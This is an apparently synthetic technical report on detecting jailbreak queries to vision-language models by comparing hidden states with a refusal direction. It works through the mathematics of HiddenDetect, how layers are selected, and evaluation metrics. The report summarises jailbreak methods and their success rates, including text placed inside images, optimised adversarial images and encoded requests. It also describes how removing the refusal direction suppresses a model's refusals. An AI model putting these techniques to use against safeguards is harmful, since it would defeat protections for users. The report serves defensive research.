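# Detecting malicious queries to multimodal models by cosine similarity to a refusal direction: how it works and where it fails

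## What does a detector of malicious image-and-text queries have to do?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. A user can send it a photograph with a question about it and get an answer in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings and pictures that get around the refusal. A detector of malicious queries is a separate check on the input. It examines the image and text together and flags malicious queries, preferably before the model starts to answer.

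One family of detectors measures how strongly a model's internal state points towards refusal while the model processes a query. The best-known example for vision-language models is *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which uses cosine similarity to compare the state at each layer with a vector representing refusal words.

In this report, a malicious query is any text, or image with text, that asks for harmful help, openly or in disguise. The term "jailbreak" is narrower and means a query built to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A detector needs to catch both without flagging harmless queries.

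### From an image and a text to one sequence

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical multimodal model as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The third part is the language model itself, usually an off-the-shelf one that had its safety training on text before the encoder was attached.

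Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe how a model combines an image with text. The image encoder splits the image into equal patches and produces one vector per patch. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. It then places the patch vectors before the token vectors in a single sequence, and the language model processes the whole sequence.

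It does so in layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the vector that stands at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. The term $f$ comes from a small network that processes each position separately. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, an open model often used in research on these detectors, has 32 layers, so a query produces 32 successive hidden states at each position.

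Detectors mostly use the last position because it has access to the entire query and because the model's reply starts there. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole query. To start its reply, the model multiplies the final hidden state at that position by its output matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the first token from those scores. If that token is going to be "Sorry", the hidden state must already contain the information that leads to the refusal.

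Zhang and colleagues checked the route by cutting attention links, nine layers at a time, and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the path from the image to the question words in the lowest layers cut that probability by about 60% on average, with a second, smaller drop around layer 10. Blocking the path from the question words to the last position reduced it in the middle layers, by up to about 30% on one type of question. Blocking the direct path from the image to the last position mostly had little effect. The image content therefore passes into the question words first and reaches the last position later, which suggests that the last position in an early layer is a poor place to look for what an image contains. These were harmless questions with answers of a word or a short phrase, so assuming that information in malicious queries takes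 the same path is an extrapolation. Calling the last hidden state a "summary" is also a slight overstatement, because it holds what the model needs for its next token, which may not include a judgement about harm.

### How harmful requests arrive

The simplest malicious query is a plain text question, and models do not refuse all of these. In 2023, Gong and colleagues wrote 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of 10 topics, and tested six open models on them. On average, the models gave a prohibited answer to 44.8% of the questions within five attempts.

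Disguised text is harder to detect. Gong and colleagues list several kinds of disguise from earlier work: translation into languages with little training data, ciphers, stories nested inside stories, and strings of characters that an optimisation procedure finds and appends to the request. These range in how odd they look from optimised strings, which are gibberish, to nested stories, which can be fluent prose.

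Gong and colleagues' FigStep attack writes the harmful request inside an image and pairs it with neutral text that refers to the image. Average success on the six models rose to 82.5%. To isolate the effect of the image, they also compared the same wording as typed text and as an image on 50 of the questions. LLaVA complied with 60% of the requests when they were typed and 92% when they were in the image. The rate rose from 30% to 90% for MiniGPT-4 and from 0% to 82% for CogVLM. FigStep has since become a standard test set for detectors. Jiang and colleagues use it twice, once with the images and once with the requests as text.

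Gong and colleagues projected the last layer's hidden vectors for harmful and harmless queries onto two dimensions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were separate when the request was text but overlapped when it was an image. A two-dimensional projection of one layer can miss a difference that exists elsewhere in the network, but the result is a reason not to assume that hidden states will always distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones.

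A related picture can also help an attack. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5 refused harmful questions paired with an unrelated photograph but answered many more of them when the photograph was relevant. They built a benchmark of 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. They removed the key phrase from each question and supplied it in three types of image, for a total of 5,040 image-text pairs: a generated picture, the phrase as writing, or both. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average success rate was 41.0% for text alone, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the writing and 72.1% with both. On average, then, the writing raised the success rate much more than the picture did, which makes much of MM-SafetyBench very similar to FigStep.

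MM-SafetyBench also includes scenarios on legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation, and Liu and colleagues themselves say that the key phrases in these are typically not harmful. The three scenarios make up 406 of the 1,680 questions, almost a quarter. If a test labels the whole benchmark malicious, a detector gets credit for flagging a request for investment advice.

The remaining large group is images altered by optimisation. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute how each pixel affects the probability of a harmful answer and adjust the pixels to raise it. Some methods, such as UMK, optimise the image and a piece of text together. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) ran five such attacks on a MiniGPT-4 model and measured success rates from 15.4% to 62.9%. It also covers attacks that fit none of the older groups. Some scramble the image or fill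 it with distractions, and another, MML, encodes the request and has the model decode it.

How well these attacks still work depends on the model. In Jia and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded 4.2% of the time on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and between 28% and 51% of the time on five open models. Their criterion also required a reasonably detailed answer, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 82.5% from 2023. MML did better against some commercial systems, succeeding 50.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The general weakness persists in newer models. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models in *MME-Safety* and say that combined image-and-text inputs easily get past safeguards designed for a single kind of input.

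### A score and a threshold

A detector of malicious image-and-text queries gives each query a score, which should be higher for malicious queries, and flags the query if its score exceeds a threshold. HiddenDetect computes the score from hidden states. A perplexity detector measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and self-evaluation prompts a model to say whether the query or an answer is harmful.

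Choosing the threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored about 200 harmless image questions and set the threshold at the 90th percentile, so one in ten of those questions triggers a false alarm. The share may be quite different for other harmless questions.

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of malicious queries that it catches. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. A fair way to compare detectors is to fix the false-positive rate at, say, 1% or 5% and compare their detection rates.

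The more common measure in this literature is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random malicious query scores higher than a random harmless one. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) computes it this way, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score harmless queries higher than malicious ones.

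AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can come apart badly. Take 1,000 harmless queries and 20 malicious ones. Detector A scores 2 of the malicious queries above every harmless query. The other 18 all land just below the 50 highest-scoring harmless queries, so each of them still beats 950. The AUROC is

$$\frac{2 \times 1000 + 18 \times 950}{20 \times 1000} = 0.955,$$

which looks excellent. But a false-positive rate of 1% allows only 10 false alarms, and at that threshold the detector catches 2 malicious queries out of 20. Detector B puts 14 malicious queries above every harmless one and misjudges the other 6 completely, so that each beats only 200 harmless queries. Its AUROC is a mediocre 0.76.

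| | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives (10 false alarms) | Caught at 5% false positives (50 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.955 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Detector B | 0.76 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

B is better if only 10 false alarms are acceptable. If 50 are acceptable, A is better, but 50 of its 70 alarms would be false, and that proportion rises as malicious queries get rarer.

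Real detectors often behave like A. Liang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on CogVLM against MML and found an AUROC of 0.913, but it caught none of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. On LLaVA against UMK, the AUROC was 0.931 and the detection rate was 12%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which examines detectors that use model internals, reports a detection rate of 0.416 with a mean AUROC of 0.962. It distinguishes two kinds of failure that need different fixes. In a ranking failure, the scores are in the wrong order, as with the six queries that B misses, and no threshold will help. In an operating-point failure, the order is mostly right, but a few high-scoring harmless queries push the threshold above the attacks' scores.

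The 1% limit depends on only a few harmless queries. Liang and colleagues used 400, so theirs is set by the four highest scores. The harmless image queries in Jiang and colleagues' tests come from MM-Vet, a benchmark of 218 ordinary visual questions, and 1% of those is about two. AUROC also depends on the choice of harmless queries, because it measures how well a detector separates attacks from that particular set. When Liang and colleagues kept the MML attacks on CogVLM but took the harmless queries from a different benchmark, HiddenDetect's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.694.

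### What "training-free" means, and what access it takes

Jiang and colleagues call HiddenDetect training-free because it neither adjusts the model's weights nor trains a classifier on top of the model. It still needs examples. HiddenDetect uses six safe and six unsafe queries to decide which layers to include, and some of the unsafe ones have the same format as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, two of the sources for its later tests. Its list of refusal words started from the model's own replies to harmful queries. Setting the threshold also requires at least a sample of harmless queries. The method depends on the model's earlier training too, since a model that never learned to refuse would have no refusal for the detector to measure.

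Like HiddenDetect, the detector that Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”* uses hidden states, but they train a small classifier on a few hundred harmless queries and successful jailbreaks. Such a classifier can learn the features of particular attacks, which may help it catch those attacks but miss others. HiddenDetect is less able to learn these features because it has far fewer adjustable parts.

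Both approaches require what Gan and colleagues call white-box access, meaning that the defender can inspect the model's internal activations while it runs. Companies that host their own models have this access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Customers who only get text back from a commercial model do not, so they cannot run such a detector on it. Outside researchers mostly lack this access to the largest commercial systems, so nearly all the published evidence on these detectors comes from open-weight models. Most of those are fairly small, built around a language model of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

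## How is a refusal direction built, and what does cosine similarity to it measure?

This kind of detector needs a vector that represents refusal, and there are two main ways to build one. The first, used in most work on text models, is to average a model's hidden states over harmful queries and over harmless ones, then take the difference between the two averages. The second, used in HiddenDetect, is to list words typical of refusals and use the model's output matrix to connect those words to hidden states.

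### The difference between two averages

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, set out the averaging method, which they take from Arditi and colleagues (2024). They run a model on 180 harmful and 180 harmless instructions and record the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ each time. The refusal direction is the mean over the harmful set minus the mean over the harmless set:

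$$r_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_i^{\ell}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_i^{\ell}(x)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set and $B$ is the harmless set. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector, $\hat r$. This doesn't change the cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length, but it makes it easier to add a controlled amount of the direction to a hidden state.

The states come from the last five token positions in the prompt, which hold the chat template tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. These tokens are the same for every query, so the states there carry less information about the query's particular subject.

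The subtraction is needed to isolate refusal. As a control, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) averaged refusal states without subtracting anything, and the result pointed only at generic sentence-starters such as "As", "The" and "There". The state just before any reply holds a lot of information about starting a sentence, and only a comparison with other replies removes it.

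Arditi and colleagues also showed that the direction affects behaviour. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises their result, removing the direction suppresses refusal of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Removal means subtracting the part of the state that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses both operations to check its own directions. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing this one component changes the model's answers. However, the evidence comes from text-only models.

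### Choosing among the candidates

Five positions in each of $L$ layers give $5L$ candidate directions, or 160 for a 32-layer model. Arditi and colleagues looked for a candidate that causes refusals when added and compliance when removed, and that leaves the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts roughly unchanged. They measured this last effect by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To recognise a refusal, they looked for tokens that typically open one, such as "I" or "As". Siu and colleagues point out that this check can mistake compliance for refusal, as with "I can do that!", and can miss refusals such as "Here's why I cannot help".

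COSMIC replaces the check on refusal wording with cosine similarity. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Siu and colleagues first find the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity to each other, on the reasoning that these layers encode refusal most strongly. They then try out each candidate direction. They add it while the model processes harmless prompts and remove it while the model processes harmful ones, and they average the resulting states in the chosen layers. If the candidate really stands for refusal, harmless prompts with the direction added should look like ordinary harmful prompts, and harmful prompts without it should look like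 ordinary harmless ones. The best candidate maximises the sum of those two similarities:

$$\cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

In this formula, $\bar a$ is the average for harmless prompts, $\bar b$ is the average for harmful prompts, and the signs indicate whether the direction is added or removed.

The selection still depends partly on model outputs, although Siu and colleagues describe it as entirely independent of them. They discard candidates that cause a high KL divergence in the model's outputs on harmless prompts. They also exclude the later layers. With these filters, COSMIC steers models about as well as the earlier procedure did. This is only indirect evidence that the direction is useful for detection, because a direction that works well for making a model refuse may not be the best one for separating malicious queries from harmless ones.

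There may also be no single refusal direction. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. A detector of malicious queries therefore needs examples of the right kind of refusal.

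The direction also depends on how the prompts are labeled. Siu and colleagues compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. The two comparisons would give the same direction only if the model refused exactly the harmful prompts, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently.

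### What the cosine of a hidden state measures

Once the direction exists, scoring a query takes one line. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* writes the score at layer $\ell$ as

$$s^{\ell}(x) = \cos\big(h^{\ell}(x),\, r^{\ell}\big)$$

and measures it at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, measured cosine similarity to the refusal direction at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Similarity was markedly higher for harmful prompts than for benign ones, and it rose steadily up to the layer that supplied the direction (16 in Gemma, 13 in Llama). The detectors depend on this basic observation. The harmful prompts came from standard safety datasets, so the result provides little evidence about queries that disguise their purpose.

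A small cosine similarity can still be well above chance, because almost any two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) puts the average absolute cosine between a given direction and a random vector at about 0.011 in 5,120 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is about nine times that average.

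Cosine similarity ignores the length of the hidden state. Siu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a distance measure would penalise a state for expressing the same behaviour more strongly. It also makes layers easier to compare, since hidden states tend to get longer as each layer adds to them. But the cosine measures refusal as a share of the whole state, so it also depends on the state's other components. If two states have the same component of 2 along the refusal direction, but the rest of the state has length 10 in one and 20 in the other, their cosines are 0.196 and 0.100.

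A bigger problem is that all hidden states share a common component, which can raise their cosine similarity. The cosine of two raw states depends on where the origin is, although Siu and colleagues write that cosine similarity needs no "origin-dependent frame". For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995, although the difference between the vectors is unchanged. A large shared component may also explain why Siu and colleagues found abnormally high cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts in Gemma-2-27B. They suggest that this similarity could make a good refusal direction very hard to extract, but a shared component would produce the same high figure even if the two groups were easy to tell apart.

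The averaging method subtracts this shared component when it builds the direction, but the formula for $s^{\ell}$ does not subtract it from the query being scored. A score of zero therefore does not mean "no refusal", and harmless queries may all sit at some positive or negative baseline. A threshold could absorb a constant baseline, but this one varies with the norm of the rest of the state. The obvious remedy is to subtract the harmless average from the query's hidden state before taking the cosine. Marshall and colleagues (2024) do something similar for steering. In their method, as Siu and colleagues describe it, removing refusal returns a state to the harmless baseline instead of to zero.

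### HiddenDetect's list of refusal words

Jiang and colleagues build their refusal vector from the refusal words that appear most often in the model's replies to harmful image-text pairs. One such pair is a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?"

Jiang and colleagues then look for more refusal-related words inside the model. For each layer, they multiply the hidden state at the last position by the output matrix, as the model itself does after its final layer. This operation, called vocabulary projection or the logit lens, produces a score for each token, called a logit. They inspect the five highest-scoring tokens, add any refusal-related ones missing from the list, and repeat this until they find no substantial new ones. Their description includes no rule for judging which tokens count as refusal-related.

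The refusal vector $r$ has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token. The published list has 20 tokens:

| Kind (this grouping is not Jiang and colleagues') | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Apology or regret | sorry, Sorry, sadly, unfortunately, unfortunate |
| Harmful content | crim, criminal, conspiracy, illegal, dangerous, deadly, harmful, explicit |
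| Warning | alarm, caution, warning |
| Other | shame, shouldn, contrary, Subject |

Only five of the 20 are apologies. More than half are warnings or descriptions of harmful content, so the "refusal" vector largely represents words about danger and crime. That may help detect jailbreaks, in which the model identifies a dangerous subject but answers anyway. It could also raise the score of a harmless question about criminal law or a photograph of a warning sign. Vocabulary projection can pick up subject matter. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to image positions and gets words for what each patch shows.

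Some entries are fragments of words: "Shouldn" is the start of "shouldn't", and "crim" could begin several words. "Contrary" and "Subject" are harder to explain. "Subject" might come from requests for phishing emails, since email drafts often begin with a subject line. If so, the token is a sign that the model is about to comply, and an innocent request for help with an email would also make it more likely.

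The published list also omits "unable" and "cannot", which is odd because Jiang and colleagues give both as examples of the frequent refusal words they started from. Someone who rebuilt the vector from the description would probably get a different one. The list also lacks "I", the first word of many refusals. Prakash and colleagues, citing Arditi and colleagues, use the probability of "I" at the last position as a guide to whether a jailbreak succeeds. Leaving "I" out makes sense for HiddenDetect, because many helpful answers also start with it, but it means the score doesn't estimate how likely the model is to begin a refusal.

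Jiang and colleagues say that the vector captures refusal semantics grounded in both images and text. The images influenced the vector only by affecting which words went onto the list.

### The layer score, worked through

Write $W$ for the output matrix, with one row $w_t$ for each token $t$, and $z = W h_\ell$ for the logits at layer $\ell$. The layer score is

$$F_\ell = \cos(W h_\ell,\, r) = \frac{z \cdot r}{\|z\|\,\|r\|}$$

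Since $r$ is 1 on the $K$ refusal tokens and 0 elsewhere, the dot product $z \cdot r$ is just the sum of the refusal tokens' logits, and the length of $r$ is $\sqrt K$. So

$$F_\ell = \frac{\sum_{t \in R} z_t}{\sqrt{K}\;\|z\|}$$

where $R$ is the set of refusal tokens. Each logit is itself a dot product, $z_t = w_t \cdot h_\ell$. Adding up the refusal rows into one vector $u = \sum_{t \in R} w_t$ gives

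$$F_\ell = \frac{u \cdot h_\ell}{\sqrt K\,\|W h_\ell\|} = \frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt K} \cdot \frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|W h_\ell\|} \cdot \cos(h_\ell, u)$$

HiddenDetect therefore also compares the hidden state with a direction in the model's hidden space, $u$, which is the sum of the refusal tokens' output vectors. The first factor is a constant, and the second depends on the hidden state's direction but not its length. The averaging method estimates a new direction at each layer from examples, while $u$ comes from the weights at the end of the model and is the same at every layer.

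To see what size of number to expect, let the logits have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and let the refusal tokens' average logit lie $m$ standard deviations above the mean. The squared length of $z$ is $V(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, and the refusal logits add up to $K(\mu + m\sigma)$. Substituting both gives

$$F_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{K}{V}} \cdot \frac{\mu + m\sigma}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

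With $K = 20$ and $V = 32{,}000$, the square root is 0.025. If the mean logit is zero, the rest reduces to $m$, and

$$F_\ell = 0.025\,m$$

If the refusal words are two standard deviations above the average, the score is 0.05, and if they are four above, it is 0.1. A score near 1 would require about 40 standard deviations. The factor also depends on vocabulary size. A model with a 150,000-token vocabulary and the same 20 refusal words has a factor of 0.0115, so a threshold chosen on one model will not carry over to another.

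The score uses the average over the 20 tokens, so smaller rises in several tokens can produce a higher score than a large rise in one. If "Sorry" alone is 20 standard deviations above the mean and the other 19 tokens are exactly at it, then $m = 1$ and the score is 0.025. If the eight words about harmful content are each 5 standard deviations above the mean and the other 12 tokens are at it, then $m = 2$ and the score is 0.05. The second query gets twice the score, even though the model may well be about to apologise in the first case and may just be processing a question about crime in the second.

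### A shift that the model ignores and the score does not

The example assumed a mean logit of zero, but nothing in the model requires that. A model turns logits into word probabilities with the softmax function, and adding a constant $c$ to every logit cancels out of it:

$$\frac{e^{z_t + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_t}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training a model to predict words therefore does not directly push the mean logit toward zero or keep it constant across queries. The layer score, however, depends on the mean logit. The table gives $F_\ell$ for three values of $m$ at different mean logits, with $K = 20$ and $V = 32{,}000$ as before. Within each column, the word probabilities are identical.

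| Mean logit | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3\sigma$ | −0.024 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| $-\sigma$ | −0.018 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| $0$ | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| $+\sigma$ | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| $+3\sigma$ | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.047 |

A query whose refusal words do not stand out at all can score higher (0.024) than one whose refusal words stand out by three standard deviations (0). If $\mu/\sigma$ is about the same for all queries at a given layer, the score still ranks queries by how much their refusal words stand out, and only the threshold has to change. If $\mu/\sigma$ varies, for example between photographs and pictures of text, the score partly measures that variation. Anyone with access to the model could quickly check whether it varies.

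Subtracting the mean logit from $z$ before taking the cosine fixes this by making the score exactly $0.025\,m$, whatever the shift. Centring $r$ as well turns the score into the ordinary correlation coefficient between the logits and the word list. Neither step needs examples or training. In the hidden space, the correction amounts to subtracting the average output vector from each refusal word's output vector, much as the averaging method subtracts the harmless mean.

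Doubling every logit leaves $F_\ell$ unchanged but changes the probabilities a lot. A token that was 7.4 times as likely as another becomes about 55 times as likely. So the cosine is the same whether refusal words are slightly favoured or almost certain, if the logits differ only in scale.

Jiang and colleagues projected the logits of FigStep queries and harmless MM-Vet questions onto the refusal vector and found the clearest separation at layers 22 to 24 of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. They write that the benign queries have the stronger refusal projections in those layers, although malicious queries should score higher for the detector to work. This could be a wording error, or their plots may show the effect of vector length. A projection is the cosine $F_\ell$ multiplied by the length of the logit vector, so harmless queries with longer logit vectors could have larger projections but smaller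 cosines.

### Using the output matrix on earlier layers

Vocabulary projection applies the output matrix to states from intermediate layers, which it never receives in normal use. *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains that developers do not typically train language models for this, so the states and the matrix often do not match. A layer can hold information in a form that later layers use but that the output matrix does not translate into the right words. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that early layers often yield superficial or apparently unrelated words, and that information the model relies on later may not appear among the top tokens. These problems also affect the word list, since Jiang and colleagues took their extra words from the top five at every layer.

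How early the projection becomes useful depends on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. For vision-language models, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the margin between the logit of the correct answer and those of its competitors. In LLaVA-1.5, this margin changed little from layer 0 to layer 16. The correct answer began to emerge around layer 21, and the margin peaked at layer 24. It peaked at layer 14 in PaliGemma and at layer 27 in Qwen2-VL.

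The LLaVA-1.5 peak is close to where Jiang and colleagues found their clearest separation in LLaVA-1.6, although one test concerned ordinary answers and the other refusal. A low score in an early layer is therefore ambiguous, because the model may not yet represent the harm, or may represent it in a form that the output matrix cannot convert into words. Prakash and colleagues' results somewhat support the second explanation, since they found that harmful prompts aligned with an averaged refusal direction from early layers on. But their models took only text, and in a vision-language model, image content may not be represented until later layers.

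The tuned lens is an attempt to repair the mismatch. Its designers train a small correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and apply it before the output matrix:

$$z = W(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

This correction brings the predictions of earlier layers closer to those of the final layer. HiddenDetect would no longer be training-free if it used the correction, and its detection might not improve. When a jailbreak succeeds, the final layer predicts a compliant answer, so making earlier layers resemble the final one could remove the trace of refusal that the detector needs.

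A smaller technical question is whether to normalise the hidden state first. A language model does not multiply its last hidden state directly by the output matrix. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, it applies a normalisation layer before that. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) and *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) both include this step when they project earlier layers. Jiang and colleagues' formula leaves it out. In Llama-type models, the step is

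$$\text{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

where $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$, and $g$ is a learned list of factors, one per entry. The division changes only the length of $h$, so it has no effect on a cosine. Multiplying by $g$ stretches some entries more than others, which turns the vector and changes $F_\ell$.

The published results depend on what the code does here, even if it differs from the formula. Jiang and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who wants to reproduce their numbers would need to check this point in code/test.py, the script that runs the evaluation. Following the formula exactly can also cause a problem. For Llama-type models, the widely used Transformers library returns the last layer's state after normalisation and all the earlier ones before it. Multiplying each state by $W$ would then treat the last layer differently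 from the others, which matters because HiddenDetect uses the last layer as its reference when it selects layers.

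## How are layers chosen and their scores combined?

A query to a 32-layer model produces 32 layer scores, each the cosine similarity between that layer's projected hidden state and the refusal vector. To get a single number to compare with the detector's threshold, Jiang and colleagues choose a range of layers once for each model and add up the scores in that range.

### Choosing the range

The choice rests on six unsafe and six safe example queries. In each group, four queries have an image and two are text only. Jiang and colleagues compute the layer score $F_\ell$ of every query at every layer, average the scores within each group, and subtract:

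$$F'_\ell = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{x \in U} F_\ell(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{x \in S} F_\ell(x)$$

Here $U$ is the unsafe group and $S$ the safe group. The list of these differences, one per layer, is the refusal discrepancy vector. A positive entry means the unsafe examples, on average, pointed more strongly towards the refusal words at that layer than the safe ones.

Jiang and colleagues found that the discrepancy is positive after the first few layers, generally rises with depth, and falls again near the end. They suggest that deeper layers represent the query's meaning better, but that the final layers also help fulfill the request. The averages are consistent with this explanation but aren't enough to confirm it.

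The last layer's discrepancy then becomes the baseline. With layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, the range runs from the first layer above the baseline to the last one above it:

$$s = \min\{\ell : F'_\ell > F'_{L-1}\}, \qquad e = \max\{\ell : F'_\ell > F'_{L-1}\}$$

The reasoning is that many of the unsafe examples are jailbreaks that work, so the last layer, which produces the first word of the reply, should be fairly bad at telling the two groups apart. A layer that does better contains information that the reply doesn't show. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, the rule selects layers 16 to 29, which is 14 of the 32. The last layer can never be selected because its own discrepancy is the baseline. Layer 30 is also excluded, so its discrepancy must be no higher than that baseline.

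This baseline only makes sense if the model answers a good share of the unsafe examples. If it refuses all six, the discrepancy may be largest at the last layer, in which case no layer would exceed the baseline and the range would be empty. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) describes a somewhat similar case in Llama-3.1, a text-only model, where harmful and harmless queries looked the same through 95% of the layers and diverged only at the end. That study did not use HiddenDetect's word list, which might give a different result. Still, the rule could fail on a model with better safety training simply because the model refuses the examples.

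### Adding up the layer scores

For a new query, HiddenDetect combines the layer scores from $s$ to $e$ with the trapezoidal rule, a standard way to estimate the area under a curve from a few points on it. Plot the layer scores against the layer number and join neighbouring points with straight lines. Each pair of neighbours then forms a trapezoid of width 1, whose area is the average of the two scores:

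$$D = \sum_{\ell=s}^{e-1} \frac{F_\ell + F_{\ell+1}}{2}$$

Every layer inside the range belongs to two trapezoids and contributes half its score to each, so it counts once in full. The two end layers belong to only one trapezoid each, so they count half. The area is therefore the plain sum minus half of the two end values:

$$D = \sum_{\ell=s}^{e} F_\ell \; - \; \frac{F_s + F_e}{2}$$

Jiang and colleagues call this score "AUC", for area under the curve, which is easy to confuse with AUROC. The detection score $D$ is the area under one query's layer scores, whereas AUROC measures a detector's performance on a whole set of queries. Unlike AUROC, $D$ is not capped at 1, and a value of 0.5 does not indicate random guessing.

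$D$ also depends on how many layers are in the range. A query with a layer score of 0.05 throughout layers 16 to 29 gets $13 \times 0.05 = 0.65$. The same score throughout five layers would give 0.20. This is another reason a threshold does not carry over between models.

### A six-layer example

Take a model with six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and these made-up averages for the example queries:

| Layer | Unsafe average | Safe average | Discrepancy | Above the baseline of 0.012? |
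|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | no |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.018 | yes |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.008 | no |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.050 | yes |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.038 | yes |
| 5 (last) | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.012 | it is the baseline |

The first layer above the baseline is layer 1 and the last is layer 4, so the range is layers 1 to 4. It includes layer 2, even though layer 2 is below the baseline.

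A new query has layer scores of 0.020, 0.024, 0.060 and 0.050 in layers 1 to 4. The three trapezoids have areas of 0.022, 0.042 and 0.055, which add up to 0.119. The shortcut gives the same answer, because the plain sum is 0.154, half the sum of the two end values is 0.035, and the difference is 0.119.

The same formula gives an average score of 0.143 for the unsafe examples and 0.057 for the safe ones. A threshold of 0.100, halfway between them, would flag the query, which scored 0.119.

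### What the selection adds

Jiang and colleagues tested the layer selection by scoring queries with the selected layers, with all layers, and with only the layers outside the selected range. FigImg contains FigStep requests as images of text, and FigTxt contains FigStep requests as plain text.

| Layers used | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
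| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| Selected layers left out | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

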